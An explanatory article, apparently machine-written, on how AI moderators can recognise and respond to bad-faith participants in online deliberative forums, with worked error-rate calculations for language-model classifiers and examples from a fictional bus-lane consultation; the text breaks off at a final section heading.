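# How AI Moderators Should Handle Bad-Faith Participants in Deliberative Forums

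## Deliberative forums, AI moderators and the meaning of bad faith

A deliberative forum is an organised discussion in which people exchange reasons on a shared question, often to inform a decision. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes forums on energy policy in Texas, on constitutional change in Mongolia and Chile, and on AI agents in five countries at once. In the traditional format, everybody travels to one place and a trained moderator sits with each small group. Moving the discussion online removes most of the travel and venue costs and lets many more people take part, but there are then too few trained moderators. Alice Siu of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy said in *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (Stanford HAI, 2020) that training thousands of them would be too hard.

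This shortage is one reason organisers turn to AI moderators. An AI moderator is an AI system that filters contributions, guides the discussion or sanctions participants. Sanctions range from formal warnings to comment removal and bans. Facilitation means only guiding the discussion, for example by inviting quiet people to speak. Usage varies between fields. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) reports that computer scientists mostly use the term "moderation", meaning flagging or removing content, while social scientists use "facilitation", meaning a wider range of interventions.

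Some people join a forum to disrupt it or to steer its outcome by deceit. An AI moderator that acts against them can also silence sincere people who are angry or hold unpopular views.

An invented example shows how hard the two are to tell apart. A town council proposes to turn one lane of the main road into a bus lane and opens an AI-moderated online forum on the plan. An angry resident writes that the councillors are "liars who made up their minds a year ago" and that the lane will remove the only parking space she can use to get her father to the clinic. A polite man asks for evidence that bus lanes shorten journeys. When a neighbour posts a traffic study, he thanks her, asks about its method and about other towns, and two days later asks for the same evidence again. A joker proposes flooding the road and running gondolas. Twenty accounts, all opened in the same week, post in nearly the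 same words that the lane will kill the high street. One person may be running all twenty, or twenty shopkeepers may have copied a paragraph from their association's newsletter.

What an AI moderator can do about any of these people depends first on the kind of forum.

### Comment-and-vote systems

In Polis and Remesh, two systems for large consultations, participants submit short statements and react to other people's, typically by voting. Machine-learning software then groups participants by shared opinions and highlights where the groups agree or divide, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They consider this design limited because it works on separate statements and votes, so much of the reasoning behind people's views never enters the analysis.

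Software also chooses which statements each Polis participant sees. It selects them semi-randomly because a large conversation can contain a thousand comments or more, while participants vote on 20 to 60 on average. The person who owns the conversation approves and rejects comments, according to *Moderation*, guidance from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit organisation behind Polis. Under the default setting, "strict" moderation, no comment appears until the owner accepts it. Under "permissive" moderation, comments appear at once and the owner can remove them later. The guidance advises owners to reject gibberish, duplicates and comments that contain two ideas, since nobody can tell which one a voter agreed with. Participants do not learn whether the owner accepted their comments.

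None of this requires a judgement about motives. In the bus-lane forum, the owner would keep one of the twenty near-identical posts and reject the other nineteen as duplicates, whoever wrote them. But the twenty accounts could still vote, and votes decide which posts rank highest in this kind of forum.

One protection against sheer numbers is bridging, which ranks contributions by the approval they get from groups that usually disagree. Suppose 100 people vote on the bus lane, and their votes sort them into 80 who mostly drive and 20 who mostly take the bus. "Scrap the lane" wins approval from 90% of the drivers and 10% of the bus users, or 74 people. "Run the lane only at rush hour" wins approval from 65% of the drivers and 60% of the bus users, or 64 people. A plain count puts "Scrap the lane" first. A simple bridging score, which multiplies the two groups' approval rates, puts the rush-hour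 plan first, with 0.39 against 0.09. Twenty new accounts that all vote with the drivers would change this result very little. However, bridging also gives a low rank to a statement with strong support in only one group, even if it is sincere and important to that group.

### Group statements drafted by AI

The Habermas Machine removes all direct contact between participants. It is designed to find common ground in a small group and is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who emphasised communication as the route to mutual understanding. It consists of two large language models, AI systems that process and produce text. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

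1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for instance 32 of them.
3. The second model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a method from the theory of elections and shows the group the winner, or the top few candidates for the participants themselves to rank.
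5. Participants write critiques of the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects again with the critiques in hand.

In the experiments, a round on one question took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more highly than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. When the developers tested which components mattered, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most. They also examined how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions, with mixed results.

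In such a system, other participants see only the group statement, so the angry resident's insults would reach nobody and the polite questioner would have no one to question. A dishonest participant can still submit a false opinion or a tactical critique, and its effect is harder to see than an insult in a thread.

### Live small groups

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform hosts spoken discussions by video. Its designers built it for Deliberative Polling, a method James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers poll a representative sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. Gelauff and colleagues report that more than 30,000 people had taken part on the platform by December 2025.

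A room ideally holds 8 to 15 people. Anyone who wants to speak presses a button and joins a visible queue, and each turn lasts 45 seconds by default. A participant with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which sometimes mentions an argument the group has discussed little. The organisers vet those arguments beforehand. Participants vote on when to move to the next item. The designers gave the software no moderator's persona so that people would talk to each other.

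AI transcribes the discussion live and estimates the toxicity of each contribution, the usual technical term for abusive or disrespectful language. If the score passes a threshold or the contribution contains a listed word, the software polls the other participants and sends the result to a human supervisor, who can message the speaker, mute them temporarily or block them permanently. Participants had more power in the version that Stanford HAI described in 2020, in which a majority of listeners could cut a speaker off for a few minutes. Gelauff and colleagues now require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussion, because these can affect a conversation irreversibly.

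The queue limits the polite questioner without anyone having to decide whether he is sincere, because after 45 seconds he goes to the back like everyone else.

### Threaded debate

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, a member posts an opinion and others try to change it through written argument in the thread. If they succeed, even in part, the member awards a delta (∆) to mark the change. Korre and colleagues distinguish deliberation, which centres on sharing opinions, from debate, which is competitive. The forum has elements of both.

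ChangeMyView makes good faith a condition of entry. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reproduces the forum's rules, which require people who post an opinion to hold it personally, to be open to changing it and to be available for replies within three hours. Commenters must not be rude or hostile, and they must not accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their view. *MoMoE* (2025), which presents a framework for AI-assisted moderation, lists this last rule as "No bad-faith accusation". Members who suspect that someone is only pretending to meet the rules can report the post to the moderators but cannot say so in the thread. The rule makes sense because an accusation of bad faith, true or not, ends an exchange of reasons.

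Humans carry out most moderation actions on Reddit, and removals make up 76.4% of bot actions, according to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025). In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that 43 moderators of one Reddit community removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. A removal there counts as a public formal warning. Commenters can appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. AI can help members before a moderator has to step in. *Thread With Caution* (2022) presents a tool that helps people notice rising tension in their own discussions.

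Researchers like r/changemyview because the delta gives them a rare record of changed minds. However, *Change My View?* (2026) cautions that the subreddit's members choose to join a forum for good-faith debate. A town forum on a contested road will attract people who made no such choice.

### Bad faith, trolling, sealioning and dissent

Bad faith means taking part while only pretending to share the forum's purpose of exchanging reasons or honest opinions. Nobody can observe a person's purpose directly, so researchers count bad faith by looking for outward signs. *In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) examines replies to posts by news outlets and US government agencies on Twitter/X. Its signs of bad faith include dismissing evidence, changing the topic, making personal attacks, making accusations without evidence, and using a sarcastic or aggressive tone. Its signs of good faith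 include relevance, reasoned disagreement and a respectful tone.

This list misjudges both the angry resident and the polite man in the bus lane example. The resident attacks the councillors personally, accuses them without evidence and uses an aggressive tone, but she means every word. The man stays on topic and is respectful throughout, and any one of his questions, read alone, would pass as good faith. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into two classes simplifies a spectrum, but a finer scale built from the same signs would still penalise the resident's anger.

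Trolling is posting to provoke or disrupt rather than to make a point. In *Trolling in Asynchronous Computer-Mediated Communication* (2010), the linguist Claire Hardaker offers a working definition that adds disguise. A troller poses as someone who sincerely wants to belong to the group but really intends to cause disruption or conflict for their own amusement. This disguise separates trolling from ordinary malicious rudeness, which succeeds only if the target recognises the intention to offend. Hardaker also warns that groups differ in what they tolerate: "one person's active debate is another person's troll".

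Humour also makes bad faith harder to identify. In the focus groups for *Multidimensionality of online trolling behaviors*, North American college students distinguished light-hearted trolling from the anti-social kind that dominates the research. The resulting typology separates humorous trolling from humour that is not trolling. The gondola proposal could fit either category. It may be an attempt to derail the thread or a resident's way of calling the whole plan absurd.

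Sealioning is a form of trolling in which someone wears people down with endless polite requests for evidence while ignoring the answers. The word comes from a 2014 comic strip by David Malki, in which a woman says she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears, politely asks her to justify herself, and follows her and her partner into their home. The questions take far less effort to ask than to answer, and if the target loses patience, the questioner can pose as the injured party.

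Singal, in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, objects to the term "sealioning" because the animal in the strip has just heard a hostile remark about its species and makes a fair request for evidence. Malki has replied that the sea lion represents a kind of behaviour, not a kind of person. Singal's point still matters for moderation, because people can use the label to avoid a legitimate question. Requests for evidence can also help guard against trolls. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) reports that members of a Reddit forum linked to GamerGate, a bitter conflict in video-game culture, often asked one another for evidence to make sure that a poster was not trolling. A request for evidence is therefore a poor sign of sealioning by itself, and what the questioner does with the answer is a better one.

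Participants can act in bad faith without wanting to disrupt the discussion. If one lobbyist runs all twenty new accounts in the bus-lane forum, the lobbyist wants the discussion to run smoothly and produce a false picture of local opinion. But if the accounts belong to twenty shopkeepers who copied the newsletter, their posts are dissent, meaning sincere disagreement with the majority, the organisers or the rules, however heated. The angry resident is also dissenting when she claims that the council has already decided. She is objecting to the forum itself, and organisers have an interest in not hearing that objection.

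### Civility and sincerity

Bad manners and bad faith can each occur without the other, as the bus-lane forum shows. Many moderation rules deal with manners, and it is easy to mistake bad manners for evidence of bad faith.

| | Sincere | Insincere |
|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | A resident who calmly argues for or against the lane | The polite questioner, if he has no interest in the answers |
| **Uncivil** | The angry resident | A troll who insults bus users to start a fight |

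A toxicity score helps to separate the top row from the bottom one but gives little help with the columns, so a moderator that relies on it will stop the angry resident and let the questioner continue. Human enforcement of conduct rules can have the same effect. Stuart Johnson, who moderated r/changemyview for several years and removed at least hundreds of comments under one such rule, wrote that it "rewards aloofness and punishes sincerity". He thought the trade-off acceptable as a way to prevent flame wars, but the rule favoured people who pretended to be wise over people with experience and deeply held opinions. A forum may have good reasons to require civility, but it should tell the angry resident that she broke a civility rule, not that she is a troll.

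The joker has no fixed place in the table, which is an instance of Poe's law. In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, Nathan Poe wrote that someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it includes a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humour. Internet users have since applied the remark to extreme views of every kind. The confusion also lets people post something vicious in earnest and then say they were joking when others object.

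Korre and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models struggled with irony and humour. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably do better. But Poe's law describes cases where the text contains too little information to show what the writer intended, and a more capable model cannot recover what is missing. A moderator can learn more about the gondola proposal by asking its author what he meant than by analysing the sentence again.

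### Measuring a moderator's mistakes

Any system that flags bad faith will flag some sincere comments and miss some insincere ones. In the test by Chen and colleagues, human coders judged 271 of 397 replies to be in bad faith and 126 in good faith. ChatGPT-4, using the same criteria, flagged 275 replies as bad faith, including 252 that the coders had also judged to be in bad faith. The model thus flagged 23 good-faith replies and missed 19 bad-faith ones.

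| Measure | Meaning | Result in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all comments that really are in bad faith | 271 of 397, or 68% |
| Recall | Share of the bad-faith comments that the system catches | 252 of 271, or 93% |
| Precision | Share of the system's flags that are correct | 252 of 275, or 92% |
| False-positive rate | Share of good-faith comments that the system wrongly flags | 23 of 126, or 18% |

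"Really" needs a qualification here, because the standard of truth was the coders' verdict and not any knowledge of what the authors intended. Even on that standard, the precision of 92% looks reassuring while nearly one good-faith author in five gets a false accusation. Precision stays high only because two-thirds of the replies were in bad faith to begin with, which leaves few sincere people to accuse. The relation is:

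precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Most deliberative forums probably have a far lower base rate of bad faith than the replies under a news outlet's posts. As a rough indication of how low it can be, moderators on r/changemyview removed 22,788 of 4,176,818 comments, or about 0.55%. This figure is only a stand-in because it includes every kind of rule-breaking, leaves out bad faith that the moderators missed, and uses a comment count that starts in 2013, two years before removals began.

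In a forum with that base rate, 55 out of 10,000 comments would be in bad faith. A detector with the recall and false-positive rate from the Twitter/X test would catch 51 of them, but it would also flag about 1,815 of the 9,945 good-faith comments. Only about one flag in 37 would be correct, so precision would fall from 92% to under 3%.

Error rates vary between forums, and a newer model may well make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4 did. But at this base rate, with recall unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 18% to about 0.5% for even half of the flags to be correct.

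## Recognising bad faith in a single comment

The 18% false-positive rate in the Twitter/X test comes from one model applying one list of criteria to one kind of comment. A forum's organisers choose their own model and write their own criteria, so they need to know how the labelling works and what causes its mistakes.

Older moderation bots only match words. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AutoModerator, Reddit's standard bot, removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". A language model can compare the whole comment with a written rule. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses language models to enforce rules "by intent, not keywords", according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Moderators choose which rules the software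 enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes matching comments. Social Media Today reports that Reddit has tried the system in about 700 communities.

### From written criteria to a verdict

Checking a single comment usually takes four steps:

1. The organisers write down the criteria, either as signs of good and bad faith or as the forum's own rules.
2. Software combines the criteria, the comment and some context, such as the post it answers, into a prompt, which is the text the language model receives.
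3. The prompt asks a question and limits the possible answers.
4. Software turns the answer into an action, such as a flag for a human moderator.

Chen and colleagues used a simple prompt that listed nine signs of bad faith and nine of good faith, followed by the original tweet and one reply. The model had to answer in one word, yes or no, whether the reply was in good faith. Such answers take little compute and are easy to count, but they don't show any uncertainty or which sign led to the answer.

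Other designs return more information. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a small safety model that receives the full policy, a question and a post, and scores the post for each of ten kinds of harm. The post counts as safe if every score is below 0.5. Raising that threshold would produce fewer false accusations but more misses. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that can briefly reason in writing about how the organisers' policy applies to the comment before it gives a verdict. A human reviewer can then see which rule the model relied on, although a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong verdict.

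### What the Twitter/X test measured

Chen and colleagues began with 601 posts from 2024 by eight news outlets and 26 US government agencies, each with at least 100 comments. They collected 31,283 unique replies and drew a random sample of 400. Two people labelled each reply independently, and a third settled disagreements. Three replies were not in English, which left 397. ChatGPT-4 then labelled the same replies:

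| | Coders: good faith | Coders: bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4: good faith** | 103 | 19 |
| **ChatGPT-4: bad faith** | 23 | 252 |

The two human coders agreed on 87.7% of the replies. Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who each call most replies bad faith will often give the same answer by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

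A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders' kappa was 0.64, which implies that they would have agreed on about 66% of replies by chance alone. Chen and colleagues call this kappa moderate and take it as a sign that good and bad faith are hard to tell apart.

The kappa between ChatGPT-4 and the final human labels was 0.75, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs at the level of a human coder. This kappa is not quite comparable to the one between human coders, which compares one individual with another, because the final labels came from a majority vote that removes some individual mistakes.

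A more serious limitation is that the coders and the model used the same criteria. Their agreement shows that the model applies the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria identify bad faith. If angry comments meet the criteria even when they are made in good faith, the coders and the model will both mislabel them, and the table will show those labels as correct.

Chen and colleagues then had the model label all 31,283 replies. It classed 81.3% of replies from verified accounts as bad faith, compared with 71.5% from unverified accounts. (The paper's abstract gives 91.7% for verified accounts, which does not match its results.) In the human-coded sample, the figures were 78% and 62%, so the difference is not just an error by the model. Replies from verified accounts also tended to appear higher on the page, so readers were more likely to see them.

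### Sincere anger and polite questions

Besides insults, aggression and sarcasm, the bad-faith list includes broad unsupported statements, "lack of depth" and simple solutions to complex problems. People often talk like this at public meetings. A shopkeeper who writes "Nobody on this street wants the bus lane, just leave the road alone" has generalised, offered a simple solution and shown little depth, but he may be entirely sincere.

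The paper's examples show that signs of bad faith, such as sarcasm and personal attacks, are not enough on their own to classify a comment. When the National Park Service warned visitors against taking selfies with bison, someone replied, "Ya really should not have to tweet this, yet here we are". The reply is a little sarcastic, but the paper includes it among its examples of good faith. It also includes a reply saying that a commentator hired by NBC News "belongs in jail", although personal attacks are on its bad-faith list. A banker's warning about political risk drew a sarcastic reply that listed illegal immigration and "rigged elections" among the real dangers, and the paper gives that reply as an example of bad faith.

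Each of these labels is defensible. The first two replies address the post, and the third arguably changes the subject. But the prompt gives no rule for weighing relevance against an insult, so whoever applies the list has to decide, and their politics could influence the decision.

By contrast, the polite man's request for evidence matches at least five of the nine signs of good faith, including concern for accuracy. Such requests can therefore be a very effective way to disguise an attempt to wear people down.

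More precise criteria would correct some of these errors. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a guide for scoring how people treat each other in conversation. Contempt for the other person raises the hostility score, while calm, firm disagreement and moral outrage about third parties do not. The angry resident's remark that councillors are "liars" would add little to her score if no councillor were taking part in the forum, but more if she said it to a councillor in the thread.

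The same guide has a separate scale for confrontational questions. Participants score high if they ask a barrage of questions meant to corner someone, or demand proof of a claim they have already dismissed. This scale would catch an aggressive cross-examiner but still miss the polite man, because he thanks his neighbour and asks one mild question at a time.

### Can a comment reveal its writer's purpose?

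Since tone is a poor guide, a prompt could ask about purpose instead. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok, the chatbot on X, took this approach when it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify trolling. The instructions describe a troll as someone who wants to cause conflict for amusement and "will abandon their own points to create more chaos". They describe a person in a heated argument as someone who cares about the topic and wants to prove a point, even with insults. Persistent questions count as trolling only if they are disingenuous, repetitive and designed to exhaust the other person.

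Under this definition, the angry resident would not be a troll, but the polite man would be if he has no interest in the answers. However, a decision rule in the same prompt undermines the definition by requiring the model to answer "yes" if the conversation contains sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation, or if someone intends to provoke or annoy. "Mild sarcasm" is the lowest level on the accompanying scale of trolling intensity. A resident who sarcastically thanks the council for "listening so carefully" would therefore be a troll under the rule but not the definition.

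The labels don't show which part of the prompt the model followed, and Migliarini and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They used the labels to describe a dataset, so a mistake did not silence anyone. Before using the prompt for sanctions, a forum would have to remove the contradiction in it.

Other parts of the prompt are worth keeping. The model can answer "uncertain" and must rate its confidence from 1 to 5. If it answers "yes", it gets a second prompt to identify the type of trolling. The types include sealioning, derailment and "frivolous joke", which covers harmless nonsense. The gondola proposal would fit "frivolous joke", but the model would first have to class it as trolling.

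The model in this study also received whole conversations, so it could detect whether someone dropped their own argument or ignored an answer. A single comment doesn't contain this evidence, so a moderator would need a record of the participant's conduct over time.

Other participants' suspicions do not make up for this. Mojica (2016), in *Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations*, separates what a writer intends from what readers think the writer intends. He collected 1,000 Reddit conversations in which a comment had drawn a direct reply containing the word "troll" or a close variant. Annotators saw the suspected comment, the one before it and the direct replies. They judged that 37.7% of the suspected comments had neither a malicious nor a playful purpose. In about a quarter of the rest, they thought the writer had hidden that purpose.

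Mojica's annotators agreed well about intention, with a kappa of 0.79 on the 100 conversations that both labelled. But they could discard any conversation they couldn't label with confidence, which a moderator cannot do. Two annotators can also agree about a writer's intention and both be wrong.

Human moderators also find purpose hard to judge. Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that moderators disputed about one case in seven. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which the logs gave a usable reason, compared with 5% of the undisputed ones. The researchers say this is because nobody can read a user's intent directly from the text.

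The researchers also tested six language models, including GPT-5 Mini. Each model received one comment, along with the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers scored the answers against the moderators' final decisions using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both approvals and removals. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute, and 0.51, hardly better than guessing, on cases where they had disagreed with one another.

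A single comment can be enough to identify a troll who makes no effort to hide. But when a dishonest participant writes exactly what a sincere one would, even a better model can't tell them apart from that comment alone. Poe's law describes a similar problem, in which readers can't distinguish parody of an extreme view from sincere belief unless the author signals their intent.

### False accusations when most comments are sincere

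False accusations remain a problem even if bad faith is much more common than the base rate of about 0.55% used in the earlier r/changemyview estimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments (5%) are in bad faith and the other 950 are in good faith.

At its Twitter/X rates of 93% recall and 18% false positives, ChatGPT-4 would catch about 46 of the 50 bad-faith comments but also flag about 173 of the 950 good-faith ones, so about four in five of its 219 flags would be wrong.

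This calculation assumes that error rates for replies on Twitter/X also apply to a forum, which may not be true. Forum comments may be longer and more carefully argued, which could make good faith easier to recognise. The 18% is also imprecise because it comes from only 126 good-faith replies. Its 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 26%, or roughly 120 to 245 false accusations. The error rates are also those of ChatGPT-4, which is an old model.

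Newer models do much better on a related but easier task. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and several other models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Where three human moderators all agreed on whether a post was rude, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. The table applies these rates to the same imaginary forum.

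| Error rates taken from | Bad-faith comments caught (of 50) | Good-faith comments flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, bad faith on Twitter/X | 46 | 173 | 79% |
| Newer models, rudeness on Bluesky (worst figures) | 48 | 86 | 64% |
| Newer models, rudeness on Bluesky (best figures) | 49 | 38 | 44% |

Even on the best figures, more than two flags in five would be wrong. Those figures are probably too favourable, because rudeness is easier to see than bad faith and the Bluesky figures leave out every post on which the human moderators disagreed.

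Results are much worse on *PluRule*, a harder test built from 13,371 rule violations in 1,989 Reddit communities. Each violation is paired with a comment from the same discussion that counts as acceptable, and a model must identify which rule, if any, each comment breaks. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compares several systems on 2,829 of these pairs. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, named the right rule for 40.9% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 31% of the acceptable comments.

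GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 55.0% of the time when it saw only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context. A system that always answered "no rule broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 is no longer the newest model, and acceptable comments from a discussion with a removal may be more borderline than ordinary ones. The test also covers all kinds of local rules, not just bad faith. Still, the test is closer to a forum moderator's work than spotting clear cases of rudeness is. A false-positive rate of 31% would mean about 290 false accusations in the imaginary forum.

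### Reducing the errors

One remedy is to show the model how moderators decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev, a model that reads ordinary text but returns a choice and a confidence value instead of a written answer. Their examples came from six large Reddit communities, with r/changemyview supplying the most. Given only the written rules, Jev chose the right rule for 37.1% of violations. Adding the five most similar past decisions raised this to 62.3%.

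Past decisions helped Jev find violations, but the share of acceptable comments it cleared barely changed, from 68.3% to 67.8%. Mazzoni and Failla also point out that a model that copies earlier moderators will copy their biases.

A second remedy is to let the model act alone only when its reported confidence is high. Given the rules and past decisions, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 in 45% of its decisions in these communities. It was right in 79.5% of those, compared with 65.1% of all its decisions. A forum could send the other cases to a person, but about one in five of the high-confidence decisions was still wrong. Half of the comments in this test broke a rule. In a forum where far fewer do, a larger share of the high-confidence flags would be false unless the model made far fewer mistakes on acceptable comments.

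Organisers can also tell the model how rare bad faith is. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests for AI systems, reproduces instructions for people who labelled questions from the website Quora as sincere or insincere. The instructions warned that insincere questions were far less common and that labellers should expect to mark most as sincere. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used has no such warning. Adding one would probably reduce false accusations but also make the model miss more bad faith. A forum should measure both effects on its own comments before relying on the warning.

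The most useful change may be to ask a model specific questions, such as whether a comment insults another participant or responds to the post above it, instead of asking for a verdict on good faith. *PluRule* finds that models detect breaches of widely shared rules, such as civility, more easily than breaches of local ones. A reviewer can also check the answers against the text. For the angry resident, the answers would show that she insulted the councillors and also gave a reason for opposing the lane, which is more informative than the label "bad faith". For the polite man's first request for evidence, they would correctly give no grounds for a flag.

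## Judging conduct over time

When the polite man asks for evidence a second time, after his neighbour has posted a traffic study, a moderator has slight grounds for suspicion. If the moderator then asks him what the study left unanswered, and he ignores the question and asks for evidence a third time, the moderator has something definite to act on and doesn't need to guess what the man wants.

A first breach of the rules can have many causes, such as a bad day, an unfamiliar rule or a moderator who missed a joke. Challenging the comment gives the participant a chance to supply what it lacked, and anyone can check the response later. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a set of guidelines for online debate, similarly asks ordinary participants to let others restate or retract a point that came out wrong, and to be extremely careful when judging anyone's state of mind.

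### How moderators use repair

Many human moderators already work this way. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 communities. Theories of deliberation define good discussion by norms such as civility, rationality and equality, but the study starts from the observation that people routinely break these norms even in discussions that turn out well.

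The moderators' own idea of quality mostly matched the theory on civility and rationality but differed from it on equality. According to a further analysis of the interviews, this was because moderators give priority to excluding bad-faith participants, whom they recognise by their repeated refusal to repair breaches of the norms.

The term "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. If one speaker asks "What do you mean?" and the other rephrases, they have repaired a misunderstanding. In a forum, the sequence starts with a breach, to which a moderator responds, perhaps with a warning or a temporary ban. The participant then rephrases, answers, apologises or refuses.

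*Assessing the quality of online dialogue* (Goddard, 2024), the doctoral thesis that introduced the norm-repair model, found that moderators cared more about the intention behind a violation than about the violation itself. They used warnings partly to discover that intention. Judging how participants behave after a challenge is therefore often a way of judging their motives on better evidence.

Interviews cannot show how often the moderators judge correctly. A moderator who warns someone and never hears from them again does not learn whether that person was a troll or a sincere resident who felt insulted.

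Wikipedia offers some evidence that repair predicts later behaviour. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks or disruptive editing. Within six months, 38.5% were blocked again, though the paper's introduction gives 18% for "established members". Editors who admitted their mistake and apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who considered the block unfair were more likely to.

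This doesn't show that apologising improves people, since cooperative editors may already be more likely to apologise. It also doesn't show that protesting a block is a sign of bad faith. Someone who was wrongly blocked has good reason to call the block unfair, and the same moderator may wrongly block them again.

The harm to equality is serious for the same reason. In theories of deliberation, equality means that everyone has the same chance to speak and be heard, and people excluded for refusing repair lose that chance. If a moderator tells the angry resident to withdraw the word "liars", she may refuse because she believes it is true. After two or three such refusals, she would fit the moderators' description of bad faith.

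A moderator can reduce this risk by asking for a change that a sincere dissenter can make without giving up her opinion. If the moderator asks the resident to replace her insults with a description of what the councillors did, she can still make her accusation. She also needs enough time to respond, because a person who works nights may not see a warning until the next day.

Software can help with repair as well as detection. In *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools*, Doan and Seering (2025) built ApoloBot, which helps people on the chat platform Discord apologise after causing harm. They interviewed moderators about it to explore how such tools might work. However, *Who, Why, and How* (2026) reports that moderators' messages rarely bring people who post harmful or illegal content back as rule-abiding members, though the messages can stop them.

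### Ordinary people on a bad day

A string of nasty comments does not always come from a nasty person. In an experiment for *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues paid 667 people in the United States to take a quiz and then discuss a news article online. They gave some participants an easy quiz and others a much harder one, and told everyone that the average score was eight out of 15. The easy group averaged 11.2 correct answers and the hard group 1.9. On a questionnaire, people who took the hard quiz reported a worse mood, with more anger and fatigue.

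Everyone then read an article that urged women to support Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primary. Some participants saw three troll comments at the top of the discussion, and others saw three civil ones. Each participant had to post at least one comment. Two experts labelled the comments without knowing which group they came from. The table shows the share they labelled as trolling.

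| | Civil comments at the top | Troll comments at the top |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy quiz** | 35% | 47% |
| **Hard quiz** | 49% | 68% |

A bad mood and bad company each raised the share of comments that experts labelled as trolling, and together they almost doubled it. But the experts defined trolling broadly, as comments that were offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke anger, "whether intentional or not". That definition includes a good deal of sincere rudeness. The experiment shows that circumstances can make ordinary people behave like trolls, but not that they make people pretend to share a forum's purpose.

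Cheng and colleagues analysed 16.5 million posts on CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013. Readers had flagged 3.5% of them as abusive or against the guidelines. People with no flags in earlier discussions wrote 26% of the flagged posts.

To see whether a bad mood carries over, the researchers compared pairs of users from the same discussion with no earlier flags. One user in each pair was then flagged and the other was not. In their next post, in an unrelated discussion, 4.6% of the flagged users were flagged again, while 2.1% of the others were flagged. The risk was highest when people posted again within five minutes and gradually fell as they waited longer.

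The surrounding discussion also mattered. When readers had flagged the first three posts in a discussion, they flagged 7.1% of later posts by other people, compared with 1.7% in similar discussions that started without flagged posts.

Finally, the researchers tested which information best predicted whether a post would be flagged. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen flagged post a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

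| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The user's overall history of flags | 0.66 |
| The posts just before this one in the discussion | 0.74 |
| Those posts plus the user's recent history | 0.77 |
| All available information | 0.78 |

A user's overall record added very little to a model that already included information about the discussion and the user's recent behaviour. But the researchers had left banned users out of the data, along with anyone whose posts moderators had all deleted. This probably excluded many of the most persistent trolls, so the result applies mainly to other users.

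Later evidence from Wikipedia gives more weight to personal history. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that editors who had been blocked before were much more likely to be blocked again than editors who had spent the same time in the community without a block were to receive one. Moderators may watch previously blocked editors more closely, which would explain part of the difference. The finding is compatible with the experiment, since circumstances and character can both matter, but it is evidence against attributing every offence to a bad day.

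An AI moderator should record the circumstances of a breach as well as the breach. Three rude comments over a month, in calm threads and after three warnings, are much better evidence of a settled habit than three within ten minutes in a hostile thread, which may come from one burst of anger.

### Openness and accusations on r/changemyview

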